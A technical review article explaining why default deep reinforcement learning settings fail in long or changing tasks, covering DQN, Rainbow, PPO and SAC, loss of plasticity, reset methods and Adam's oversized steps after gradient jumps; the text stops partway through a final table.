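# Why default deep reinforcement learning settings fail in long, changing tasks, and how neural networks lose the ability to learn

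## How DQN learns and why its training targets keep moving

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent uses rewards to learn how to act. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent learns by training a neural network. Before training starts, the designer chooses a dozen or more numbers, called hyperparameters or settings, such as how much each update changes the network and how much past experience to keep. Most commonly used values come from experiments that train one agent on one task for a fixed time. On much longer runs, and on tasks that change during training, agents with those values often become unstable or stop improving. Sometimes the network has become worse at learning than a new one would be, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Many measurements correlate with it, but Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Exploration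 and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that its causes remain unclear.

Much of the research concerns the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that a team at DeepMind built to play Atari 2600 video games from the screen image and the score. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented a first version on seven games. Later work copies the version from *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), which trained DQN on 49 games and reported play at a level comparable to that of a professional human games tester.

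### One update, step by step

DQN's network takes in the last four screen images and estimates the return of each action the game allows. The return is the sum of all later rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor, γ, for every step of delay. At DQN's value of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. A value function gives the expected return from a state, or from a state and an action together, in which case it is written $q(s,a)$ for state $s$ and action $a$. The network's hidden layers consist of ReLU units, which output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

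Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The agent acts. Usually it takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability, the exploration rate, it picks one at random.
2. It stores the transition (state, action, reward, next state) in the replay buffer, where new entries overwrite the oldest once the buffer is full.
3. It draws a batch of 32 stored transitions at random.
4. For each transition it computes a target, the number the network ought to have predicted: $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s', a'; \theta^-)$. If the game ended there, the target is just $r$.
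5. It takes one gradient step on the squared error $(y - q(s,a;\theta))^2$. The gradient lists how fast the error changes as each weight changes, and the step moves every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error.

Here, $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\theta^-$ for the weights of the target network, an older copy that stays frozen until the agent refreshes it. Suppose a transition has a reward of 1 and the target network's best next value is 10. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the current network predicts 8, the error is 2.9. DQN clips this error to 1, which limits how far a single transition can move the weights.

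Without the frozen copy, each update to the network would immediately affect its own training targets. Mnih and colleagues explain that an update that raises the estimate for one state often raises the estimates for the next state too, which raises the target. Values can then oscillate or diverge. The frozen copy delays an update's effect on the targets, which also gives the network time to fit one set of targets before they change.

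Three other agents recur in the literature. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combines DQN with six published improvements, including replaying surprising transitions more often and predicting a whole distribution of returns. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) handles continuous actions, such as joint torques, by training a separate network to choose them. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) also trains its policy directly, using data that the current policy has just collected.

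### What the settings control and where their values came from

DQN is among the simplest deep agents, yet Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, count more than 14 settings in it. Comparing these settings across papers requires care with units. The agent normally picks an action once every four emulator frames and takes a gradient step once every four actions. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, had to find the interval between gradient steps in DeepMind's code, because the published pseudocode suggests a step after every action. The usual run of 200 million frames is therefore 50 million actions and 12.5 million gradient steps. The 2015 paper gives its run as 50 million frames and about 38 days of play, which match at 60 frames a second only if the frame count excludes skipped frames.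 Frame skipping also varies between papers. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018) uses one action per five frames, so it converts 50 million frames into 10 million actions and 2.5 million gradient updates.

| Setting | What it controls | DQN (2015) | Rainbow (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | How far one gradient step moves the weights | 0.00025 | 0.0000625 |
| Initial buffer fill | Experience gathered before the first gradient step | 200,000 frames | 80,000 frames |
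| Target refresh interval | Time between copies into the target network | 40,000 frames | 32,000 frames |
| Exploration rate after its initial decline | Share of random actions | 0.1 | 0, with random noise inside the network instead |
| Optimiser | Rule that turns gradients into steps | RMSProp | Adam |

A larger batch makes each gradient less noisy, while a larger buffer mixes in data from older behaviour. DQN's buffer holds the last million transitions. DQN starts filling it before training begins because early data is scarce and repetitive. Roderick and colleagues describe the 50,000 random actions at the start as protection against over-fitting to early experience, and Hessel and colleagues say the wait keeps the updates sufficiently uncorrelated.

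RMSProp and Adam both scale each step by a running record of recent gradient sizes. Their constants set how long that record lasts and add a small number to the denominator, so that dividing by a value near zero doesn't produce a huge step. *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives averaging constants of 0.95 and a minimum squared gradient of 0.01 for DQN's RMSProp. Rainbow sets the corresponding number in Adam, called epsilon, to 0.00015. In the small test problem that Mesbahi and colleagues call dancing catch, the default DQN uses the usual library value of 0.00000001, which is 15,000 times smaller than Rainbow's.

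A "default" can be a value that ships with a software library or one that researchers take from a published agent, and the two can differ greatly. Researchers reuse published defaults in later experiments even when they change other settings. *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* keeps DQN's optimiser constants and learning rate but cuts the buffer to 20,000 transitions. Six years after Rainbow, *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) still uses Rainbow's learning rate and Adam epsilon, but with a buffer of 200,000 and a doubled batch size.

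Someone who copies the refresh interval exactly can still get the units wrong. Mnih and colleagues describe refreshing the target network every C updates in their text, but every C steps in their pseudocode. The 40,000 frames in the table correspond to 10,000 actions. *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (2017) lists 10,000 parameter updates, which is 160,000 frames at one update per four actions. Two programs with the same 10,000 in their settings files can therefore differ fourfold in how often the targets move. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) treats the interval as closely tied to batch size and to the amount of training per unit of experience, and refreshes the target network every 500 gradient steps.

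Mnih and colleagues chose the original values through informal tests on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider), because a systematic search would have taken too much computation. They then used the same values for all 49 games, training a new network for each. Hessel and colleagues tuned Rainbow's most sensitive settings by hand, one at a time, and chose the learning rate from three candidates. They also compared targets that add up 1, 3 or 5 real rewards before relying on the network's own estimate. Both 3 and 5 did well initially, but 3 was best by the end, so a shorter run might not have shown the difference.

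Some settings are chosen for a run of a known length. DQN lowers its exploration rate from 1.0 to 0.1 over the first million frames, which was a tenth of the 10-million-frame run in 2013 and a fiftieth of the run in 2015. Rainbow steadily strengthens one of its statistical corrections from the first training step to the last, a schedule that can't be set if nobody knows when training will end. *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* halves the learning rate between the first million and the fifth million iterations, and *Beyond The Rainbow* stops taking deliberate random actions at 100 million frames.

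A late drop in performance also matters less when training has a fixed end. Roderick and colleagues report that a DQN averaging over 400 points in Breakout may average only about 200 after another large batch of learning. The 2015 paper addressed this by saving the weights that had scored best in testing. That works when the aim is to end up with one good player, but it doesn't help an agent that must keep learning with its current weights.

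Settings can decide which algorithm looks best even in training runs of the usual length. In *Dopamine*, a software framework for agents of this family, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) ran four agents with their published settings and again with the framework's own uniform defaults. In Seaquest, C51 led by a large margin under the published settings, but IQN led under the uniform ones. The reversal can't be attributed to the settings alone, because the curves average only five runs and the switch also changed the game. Under the uniform defaults, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. Mesbahi and colleagues say that researchers usually choose settings by trying each candidate over the agent's whole lifetime, and propose using only the first few percent of it for this.

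### Three sources of change

In ordinary supervised learning, the correct answers are fixed before training begins. A learning problem is non-stationary when its inputs, rewards or targets change over time, and DQN's problem is non-stationary for up to three reasons.

The targets change because DQN periodically refreshes the target network. In an invented world with one state and one action, where every step pays a reward of 1 forever, the true value is 100 when γ is 0.99. A network that starts out predicting zero gets a first target of 1. If it fits each target perfectly, the next refresh raises the target to 1.99, the one after that to 2.97, and so on. The target takes about 70 refreshes to get halfway to 100 and about 460 to come within one percent. At 10,000 actions per refresh, that is 4.6 million actions, even though the world never changes. *Beyond The Rainbow* sets γ to 0.997, which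 would raise the true value in this example to 333, and coming within one percent would take about 1,530 refreshes.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, built a test environment around this point. It has ten states, each shown to the agent as an image from a standard collection of handwritten digits or small photographs. In two of the three versions, the agent earns a reward for naming the state correctly, and the next state is random whatever it does. The rules never change, so in these versions the refreshed target is the main thing that moves. Refreshing it less often makes the changes rarer but gives the network longer to settle on answers it will have to overwrite. When Lyle and colleagues refreshed it more often, however, they got poor value estimates in their harder environment.

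In a real game, the agent's own policy also changes the data. In the standard example, from Mnih and colleagues (2013), the network currently estimates that moving left is best, so samples from the left side of the screen dominate the training data. When the estimates shift to favor moving right, the data shifts too, so each update affects what the network trains on next. The replay buffer weakens this feedback loop because random samples from a million transitions average over many past policies. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes large buffers as a way to approximate the stationary conditions that neural networks were developed for.

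Finally, the environment itself may change. Abbas and colleagues give the example of a controller for a building's cooling system, which faces changing weather and drifting sensors. In their experiments, they switch the agent from one Atari game to another every 20 million frames without resetting its weights or buffer. Mesbahi and colleagues swap two entries of the agent's observation every 10,000 steps in one task, and in another they alternate the reward for certain objects between −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps. The buffer helps much less here, because it cannot cover changes that unfold over more steps than it stores, and just after a switch it is full of transitions from before the switch. A buffer of a million transitions takes another million steps to clear. Settings like these belong to continual reinforcement learning, which many papers call lifelong reinforcement learning, where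 the agent must keep adapting and has no final training phase.

All three kinds of change can be present at once, and a falling score is not enough to tell which of them is responsible. The environment of Lyle and colleagues helps narrow this down, because a changing world cannot explain any loss of plasticity there.

### Measuring plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to change its predictions in response to new training targets. To measure it, Lyle and colleagues copy the network in the middle of training, set the copy a new prediction problem that has nothing to do with the agent's task, and see how far it gets in a fixed number of steps. The original then carries on as if nothing had happened. In symbols,

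$$P(\theta_t) = b - \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta_t^*)]$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights at time $t$, $\theta_t^*$ are the weights after the fixed training budget on a probe task, $\ell$ is the remaining error on that task, and the expectation averages over many random probe tasks. The baseline $b$ is the error of a trivial answer. For numerical targets it is their variance, the error left by always predicting the mean.

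The change in plasticity over a run is $P(\theta_t) - P(\theta_0)$, which is negative when the network has lost plasticity. The baseline cancels, leaving a comparison between the trained network and the same network at initialisation.

The probe targets need to look random but still be learnable. Lyle and colleagues pass the agent's stored experience through a second, randomly initialised network, multiply its output by 100,000 and take the sine. The large multiplier gives even very similar inputs unrelated sine values. They then add the trained network's mean prediction to every target. Without that shift, a newly initialised network would have an unfair advantage, because its outputs are near zero while a successful agent's predictions usually differ from zero. Every 5,000 steps, they draw ten such functions and train the copy on each for 2,000 steps, with the same optimiser the agent uses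 for its main task.

The result depends on all of these choices. A different optimiser or a longer budget could change it, and Lyle and colleagues accept that a different family of probe tasks could too. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes a network that can no longer reduce its training error from one that still can but does badly on new inputs. The probe detects only the first problem. Lyle and colleagues prefer this measure because many reinforcement learning environments have no clean division between training and test data.

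### Forgetting and lack of capacity

Two other failures also produce low scores. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance on an old task after training on a new one. Lack of capacity means the network is too small, or has the wrong structure, to represent the answer. In an example with invented figures, three agents learn game A and then spend a long time on game B, and the experimenter probes each network at the start and at the end. The probe targets have a variance of 0.5, so $b$ = 0.5.

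| Invented agent | Score on game A, before and after game B | Probe error when new | Probe error after game B | Change in plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets | 400, then 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Loses plasticity | 400, then 400 | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.25 |
| Lacks capacity | 150, then 150 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The forgetful agent can no longer play game A but could relearn it as quickly as it learned it the first time. The agent that has lost plasticity still plays A well, and its problem appears only when it trains on a new game C, where a new network of the same design ends up outperforming it. Resetting the small network's weights would not help, because it was no better when it was new.

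A large network can also have high capacity but little plasticity. Lyle and colleagues describe a billion-parameter network that could represent a rich class of functions, but whose units have all saturated, so gradient descent can no longer train it to compute them. The older literature blurs this distinction, and Abbas and colleagues treat "capacity loss" as one of several names that earlier papers gave to the same phenomenon.

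Abbas and colleagues use a reset agent for comparison, an imaginary agent that starts again with random weights, an empty buffer and a fresh optimiser whenever the game changes. It forgets everything at each change but never loses plasticity. They estimated its performance by recording how a new agent did on its first visit to each game and repeating that curve for the later visits, rather than by running it. If an agent does worse than the reset agent when it returns to a game, forgetting alone cannot explain why, because the reset agent has forgotten just as much.

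Scores can also fall while the network's value estimates become more accurate. In an example from Roderick and colleagues, two actions have true values of 2 and 3, and the network estimates them at 0 and 1. The order is right, so the agent picks the better action. After more training, the estimates are 2 and 1. The total squared error has halved from 8 to 4, but the agent now picks the worse action.

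A low score doesn't always mean that an agent has lost plasticity, because unstable learning targets can also make it fail. Much of the field nevertheless infers plasticity from the score. *AltNet* (2025) does so openly, because nobody has identified the underlying cause of plasticity loss and a direct test is therefore difficult. This is reasonable when nothing else is likely to be lowering the score. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC agents on three simulated control tasks with varying amounts of noise in the observations and actions. Noise could speed up the loss of plasticity in the harder environments, but in the most difficult noisy settings, agents failed mainly because their learning targets were unstable, rather than because they gradually lost plasticity.

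## What happens when standard agents train for much longer than usual

An Atari agent usually trains on a single game for 200 million frames. In 2023, Abbas and colleagues trained agents for much longer, in some cases for two billion interactions over 50 days, and changed the game during training. The agents became steadily worse at learning. Other researchers have found similar declines in simulated robots, including some whose task never changed. A smaller number of experiments found little or no decline.

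### Atari games in rotation

In the main experiment, Rainbow cycled through five games in a fixed order, playing each for 20 million frames at a time, without any resets. It played relatively well on its first visit to each game, but in most games its scores then dropped sharply. It learned more slowly on each return, usually ended the visit with a worse policy, and eventually stopped improving.

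Rainbow ended up doing worse than the imaginary reset agent, so forgetting alone cannot explain the decline. The reset agent's curve only repeats Rainbow's first visit, so any luck in the first visits affects the comparison. Each curve is an average of five runs. Abbas and colleagues present the curves as a demonstration of how such agents can fail, and say the results cannot show that such failures will always occur.

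The decline persisted across several changes to the schedule. With ten games and visits of 20 million frames, the agent spent 180 million frames away from each game between visits, and its scores fell in much the same way. Visits of 10 million frames produced a milder decline, even though the agent switched games twice as often. With visits of 50 million frames, the agent played each game only twice in a billion frames, and Rainbow already scored worse on the second visit. DQN also declined over ten games, with visits of either 20 million or 50 million frames, so the components that Rainbow adds to DQN cannot fully explain the decline.

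Rainbow did much better when it trained on one game without interruption. An agent that played only Alien for the equivalent of ten visits kept reducing its training error. For the agent that rotated between games, the error grew, the weights changed less on each visit, and most of the units stopped responding. Both agents had seen the same number of Alien frames, but the rotating agent had trained on several times as many frames in total, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of switching games from the effect of training longer.

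### PPO on a simulated robot

A simulated robot makes that separation easier, because researchers can change one number and keep everything else fixed. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained PPO to make an ant-like robot with eight joints walk forward as fast and efficiently as possible. Every 2 million steps, they drew a new coefficient of friction between the robot's feet and the floor. The values ranged from 0.02 to 2.00 and were drawn on a logarithmic scale, so consecutive values typically differed by a factor of about four.

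Across 100 runs, PPO did well until the first change in friction and then kept getting worse. Changing two constants in its optimiser, Adam, slowed the decline but did not stop it. Versions with stronger remedies also lost reward at each change but then recovered, which shows that it was still possible to learn to walk at the later frictions.

PPO also failed when the friction never changed. Across 30 runs at an intermediate friction, the average reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. Experiments on this task typically end at 3 million steps, so most researchers would stop just as the reward peaked. Dohare and colleagues trained for up to 100 million steps and saw standard PPO also degrade on two other simulated robots, a hopper and a walker. They attribute the collapse at constant friction to the agent both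 forgetting a good policy it had already found and lacking the plasticity to find it again.

The problem also occurs outside robotics. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) examined agents that, like PPO, learn only from data their current policy has just collected. Plasticity loss was pervasive when the task changed, in settings from simple grid worlds to the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Several remedies developed for other kinds of agent failed in these settings, and some did worse than no remedy.

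Grieco and colleagues offer a different explanation for the robot's collapse. PPO chooses each joint's torque at random from a bell curve centred on the network's output. The curve's width, σ, controls how much the robot explores, and PPO adjusts it during training along with the weights. When Grieco and colleagues repeated the changing-friction experiment with 100 random seeds, σ collapsed together with the reward in standard PPO but stayed larger with the two most successful remedies.

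They then made standard PPO follow the values of σ recorded from one of the successful agents. It did about as well as that agent, with rewards of around 4,000. In another test, they let σ shrink as usual but reduced the learning rate in proportion to σ². This prevented the collapse, but the rewards stalled slightly above 2,000.

A small σ can harm learning in two ways. The robot tries only actions very close to its current choice, so it has little chance of finding a gait that suits a new level of friction. A given shift in the network's output also changes an action's probability much more when σ is small, so the gradients grow roughly in proportion to 1/σ. A lower learning rate addresses only the second problem, which may be why those agents remained stable but stopped improving.

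Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ alone can explain why several remedies work on this benchmark. Their strongest evidence is an experiment in which they trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets, locked one of its joints and continued training. After they reset only σ to its starting value, the arm adapted within 100 training iterations. A network that had lost its plasticity should not have recovered so easily. However, they had also reset σ periodically during the initial training, which may have protected the network before the test began. σ also cannot explain DQN's decline in Atari, because DQN picks from a fixed list of actions and has no σ. A probe task that involves no exploration could show how much of PPO's collapse comes from the network itself.

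### Many updates on one task

An agent can take many gradient steps even in a short run if its replay ratio, the number of gradient steps per environment step, is high. The ratio is a quarter for DQN and one for SAC with its usual settings. Raising it lets an agent learn more from limited experience, which is useful when experience is hard to collect, as with real robots. At a ratio of 32, an agent takes 32 million gradient steps in a million environment steps, more than twice as many as DQN takes in its usual 200 million frames.

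In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) first tested an extreme case. They let a SAC agent collect 100 transitions on a task in which a simulated four-legged robot has to run, then updated it 100,000 times on those transitions before resuming normal training. After almost a million new transitions, the agent still had not recovered. They use the term "primacy bias" for this overfitting to early experience, which damages the rest of training.

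A more realistic experiment used nine updates per step throughout training. The agent performed poorly, but a new agent with the same design and settings quickly approached the best possible performance when given the first agent's replay buffer.

In the PPO results, a low score might come from the data rather than the network, because an agent that performs badly also collects poor data. In this second experiment, a new agent learned well from the failing agent's own data, so the fault must be in the trained weights or the optimiser's running averages, which the new agent did not receive. The experiment doesn't show what had gone wrong. According to *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, later researchers have moved from explanations based on early overfitting towards properties they can measure in the network, such as dead units and growing weights.

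If the trained network is the problem, replacing it should help. Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to new random weights, cleared the optimiser's records for those layers and kept the replay buffer. They tested this on three agents: SPR, which plays Atari games; SAC; and DrQ, which controls simulated robots from camera images. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

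| Agent | What they reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Final layer of five | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | All layers | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Last three layers of seven | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

The gains range from 26 to 34 percent. For SAC, the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (389 to 609 without resets, 549 to 753 with them), so that result is less certain than the other two. Each score is the best its method achieved across several replay ratios and target lengths, so the scores show what resets can do with well-chosen settings.

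On a running task that SAC already learned reliably, resets only caused brief dips in the score. On harder tasks, such as making a simulated human run, the agent recovered after each reset and then exceeded its earlier score. Recovery usually took only a few thousand steps, because the new layers could learn from everything in the buffer. When Nikishin and colleagues periodically emptied the buffer, performance suffered badly.

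### Resets without a drop in performance

Even a brief dip in performance could be dangerous if the agent controls a real machine. With *AltNet*, a method from December 2025, an agent has two networks, and only one acts while the other learns in the background from the same experience. At fixed intervals, the acting network gets new random weights and moves to the background, and the trained one takes over. A newly reset network therefore has time to learn before it acts.

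The interval between resets, in environment steps, is

$$\frac{U}{RR \times N}$$

where $U$ is 200,000 gradient steps, $RR$ is the replay ratio and $N$ is the number of networks. With two networks and one update per step, the networks swap every 100,000 steps. With four updates per step, they swap every 25,000. In both cases, a network gets 100,000 gradient steps of training between its reset and its next turn to act.

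*AltNet* compares this method with three others on four simulated robot tasks, each lasting a million steps. One of the three is an earlier method that resets ensemble members one at a time, but in which a newly reset member can still influence the agent's actions. The figures are average returns over all of training, so both temporary drops and poor final performance lower them.

| Method | One update per step | Four updates per step |
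|---|---|---|
| SAC without resets | 430 | 409 |
| SAC with whole-network resets | 467 | 565 |
| Ensemble with staggered resets | 510 | 585 |
| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

The extra updates raised SAC's average return by more than 70 points with any of the three kinds of reset, but gave no average gain without resets. The best replay ratio for plain SAC also depends on the task. On one hopping task, its return after 500,000 steps rose from 191 at a ratio of 1 to 294 at a ratio of 8, then fell to 162 at a ratio of 32. On the four-legged running task, its average return fell from 377 at a ratio of 1 to 241 at a ratio of 4.

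AltNet's lead over the ensemble is small, and the paper's figures are not fully consistent. For the hopping task at one update per step, AltNet's result is 249 in the main text but 216 in the appendix. The evidence that resets themselves matter is stronger. Performance on the running task declined when the researchers stopped the resets after 400,000 steps, even though most of the improvement had already happened by then.

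AltNet also depends on a large replay buffer. Its performance fell noticeably when the buffer held 400,000 transitions instead of the full million. Old transitions remain accurate in these tasks because the rules never change, but in a changing environment, a buffer that keeps every transition would include outdated ones.

PPO has no replay buffer, so ordinary resets made its performance collapse. With *AltNet*, the background network could learn from the acting network's latest data instead. On the ant robot, standard PPO reached moderate rewards and then declined, as it had for Dohare and colleagues. PPO with AltNet earned nearly twice as much reward and kept that level until the run ended at 10 million steps.

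### Agents that coped with change

Abbas and colleagues also switched Rainbow between modes of a single Atari game, and some of these changes did little harm. Rainbow lost plasticity across ten modes of Breakout, but in Freeway it recovered faster each time it returned to a mode and exceeded its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it kept performing well in all but one mode.

Some of the worst declines in Breakout came in modes that change how the player controls the ball, for instance by letting the paddle catch and release it. This suggests that agents cope better when tasks are similar. But all the modes in these games change the dynamics in some way, and Abbas and colleagues say it is difficult to judge in advance how similar two tasks will be for the agent. Similarity is therefore more useful for explaining these results than for predicting new ones.

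Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, tested PPO and DQN in a world where collecting a green item earned a reward of +1 and a red one −1. During runs of 2 million steps, mostly with five seeds, they repeatedly swapped the two rewards, either all at once or gradually. They used the default settings of the software library Stable-Baselines3, which are based on the published agents but not identical to them. For example, the library's learning rate for DQN is 0.0001, while the 2015 DQN agent used 0.00025.

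PPO adapted well when the rewards changed gradually over a million steps, less well when they changed abruptly, and worst when abrupt changes came every 100,000 steps. In an appendix, Steinparz and colleagues say that the library's default settings gave reasonable performance for both agents, even when the task changed. Their main results support this only for PPO. They report that DQN "completely breaks" under every kind of reward change they tried.

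DQN probably failed here because of outdated data and too little exploration, rather than a loss of plasticity. Its buffer held a million transitions, so when the rewards swapped abruptly at step 1,000,000, every stored transition contained the old rewards. Half of them still did at step 1,500,000, and the last ones would not leave until the run ended. DQN had also reduced its exploration rate to 0.05 in the first 200,000 steps, so it rarely tried anything new. When Steinparz and colleagues cut the buffer to 100,000 or 5,000 transitions and restarted exploration at the moment of the swap, DQN recovered, so the network could still learn once it had suitable data. Few real applications could use this fix as is, because it requires knowing when the task will change.

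PPO had a similar problem after a more drastic change, when Steinparz and colleagues swapped the colours of the items and the background every 500,000 steps. It failed under the new colours but recovered immediately when the old ones returned. It coped much better when it was also rewarded for reaching situations it could not yet predict. In a longer test with a single colour swap, PPO with this reward returned to its previous performance. Insufficient exploration therefore explains at least part of what might otherwise look like a lost ability to learn.

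### Abrupt and gradual change

PPO's results in the coloured-item world suggest that the speed of a change matters as well as its size. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested this directly by keeping the tasks the same and varying only the transition between them. They used supervised learning. In one benchmark, a network has to memorise random labels for a set of images, and then a new set of random labels for the same images. Instead of replacing the labels all at once, Liu and Mou faded out the old ones and then faded in the new ones:

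$$y^{(\alpha)} = \begin{cases}(1-2\alpha)\,y_{\text{old}} + 2\alpha\,u & \text{for } 0 \le \alpha \le \tfrac{1}{2}\\ (2\alpha-1)\,y_{\text{new}} + (2-2\alpha)\,u & \text{for } \tfrac{1}{2} \le \alpha \le 1\end{cases}$$

Here $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 in small steps. With ten classes and $\alpha$ at 0.25, the target gives the old label a probability of 0.55 and each other label 0.05. For other tasks, they blended the old and new images or trained on a mixture of old and new examples. Across four benchmarks, gradual transitions substantially reduced the loss of plasticity.

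Their explanation is that training leaves the weights near a low point of the error surface. When a small change in the task moves that point slightly, gradient descent can follow it, but a sudden change may leave the weights stuck in a poor region of the new surface. Liu and Mou prove a version of this argument, assuming that the surface is bowl-shaped around the low point and that each small change in the task only slightly stretches or rotates it. Changes in a real task may affect the surface differently.

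It is also unclear how far the result applies to agents with a replay buffer. After a switch between Atari games, data from the new game gradually replaces data from the old one in a buffer of a million transitions, over 4 million frames. This resembles the mixture of old and new examples that Liu and Mou used, yet Rainbow and DQN still lost plasticity. The change may have been too fast, or the games too different, for mixing to help.

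Even slow changes in a task can make networks learn worse. Dohare and colleagues gave small networks a prediction problem in which one bit of the input flipped at regular intervals. The networks had only five hidden units, too few to represent the full answer, so they had to keep adjusting as the inputs changed. Across 3 million examples, their errors first fell and then rose, with all six activation functions and at every learning rate tested. The networks with ReLU units ended up with about the same error as a linear model.

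Abrupt change cannot explain why PPO collapsed at constant friction either. The length of the run better explains that collapse, and it also limits what the encouraging results can show. Steinparz and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 2 million steps, a point at which PPO on the constant-friction robot was still improving. Runs that short could not have revealed a later collapse in the coloured-item world, though the tasks are too different to say whether PPO would eventually have collapsed there.

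An image-recognition experiment by Dohare and colleagues shows how much results can depend on when training stops. They trained a network on five classes of image and added five more at a time until it had all 100, comparing it at each stage with a new network trained on the same classes. Earlier training made the first network more accurate than the new one up to 40 classes, but by 100 classes it was 5 percent less accurate.

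## How Adam's default constants cause oversized steps when targets change

When the targets change abruptly, the training error jumps, which makes the gradients larger. Adam, the usual optimiser in deep reinforcement learning, scales each step using a record of recent gradients. With the default constants, part of this record takes about a thousand steps to adjust to a sudden change. Until it does, Adam can move a weight more than six times as far per step as it normally would. These oversized steps quickly ruined a network in a supervised experiment, but the evidence that they explain failures in reinforcement learning is mixed.

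### How Adam sets the size of a step

Adam treats every weight separately. At training step $t$, it takes the weight's gradient $g_t$ and updates two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small early in training. Adam corrects for this before it changes the weight $\theta$:

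$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is a small number that prevents division by zero. The constants $\beta_1$ (beta1) and $\beta_2$ (beta2) set how much weight past values get in the gradient average and the squared-gradient average, respectively. The usual library values are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. An average with constant $\beta$ depends mostly on the last $1/(1-\beta)$ values, so the gradient average covers about 10 steps and the squared-gradient average about 1,000.

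If the gradient stays at the same value $g$ for long enough, $\hat m_t$ settles at $g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ at $|g|$. The weight then moves by one learning rate per step, whether the gradient is large or small. This is convenient because the same learning rate works reasonably well on many different networks. But the gradient's size cancels only while both averages reflect the same gradients.

### A hundredfold jump in the gradient

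Suppose a weight's gradient has been 0.01 for a long time, then jumps to 1 and stays there. Something similar happens in the one-state world described earlier, when the network has fit its target perfectly and the next refresh raises the target by 0.99.

Before the jump, the step is 0.01/0.01, or one learning rate. The first new gradient raises the gradient average to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. The squared average becomes 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 1, or about 0.0011, and its square root is 0.033. The step is now 0.109/0.033, or about 3.3 learning rates. By the twelfth new gradient, the gradient average has reached 0.72 but the square root is only 0.11, so the step is about 6.6 learning rates.

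Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, derived the general formula. If the gradient grows by a factor of $k$ after a long steady period, and epsilon is negligible, the step after $n$ new gradients, in learning rates, is

$$\frac{\beta_1^{n} + k\,(1-\beta_1^{n})}{\sqrt{\beta_2^{n} + k^2\,(1-\beta_2^{n})}}$$

With Adam's default constants, a fivefold jump in the gradient makes the update peak at about 3.7 times the learning rate. The peak never gets much above 6.6 times, however large the jump. After a hundredfold jump, the update stays above twice the learning rate for nearly 290 steps, and over the first 100 steps the weight travels more than four times as far as usual.

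Setting the two constants equal removes the excess completely. Each corrected average is a weighted sum over past gradients, with positive weights $w_j$ that add up to 1. When beta1 equals beta2, both averages use the same weights, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\hat m_t^2 = \Big(\sum_j \sqrt{w_j}\cdot\sqrt{w_j}\,g_j\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_j w_j\Big)\Big(\sum_j w_j\,g_j^2\Big) = \hat v_t$$

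When the two averages weight past gradients in the same way, $\hat m_t$ can never be larger in size than $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, so no sequence of gradients can move a parameter by more than one learning rate in a step. Adam's default constants weight past gradients differently in the two averages, and the same inequality then only guarantees a limit of about 7.3 learning rates per step.

A larger epsilon also limits the step by adding a fixed amount to the denominator. The table compares these options for the hundredfold jump, with step sizes given as multiples of the learning rate.

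| New gradients since the jump | Library constants | Both betas 0.9 | Both betas 0.99 | Library betas, epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
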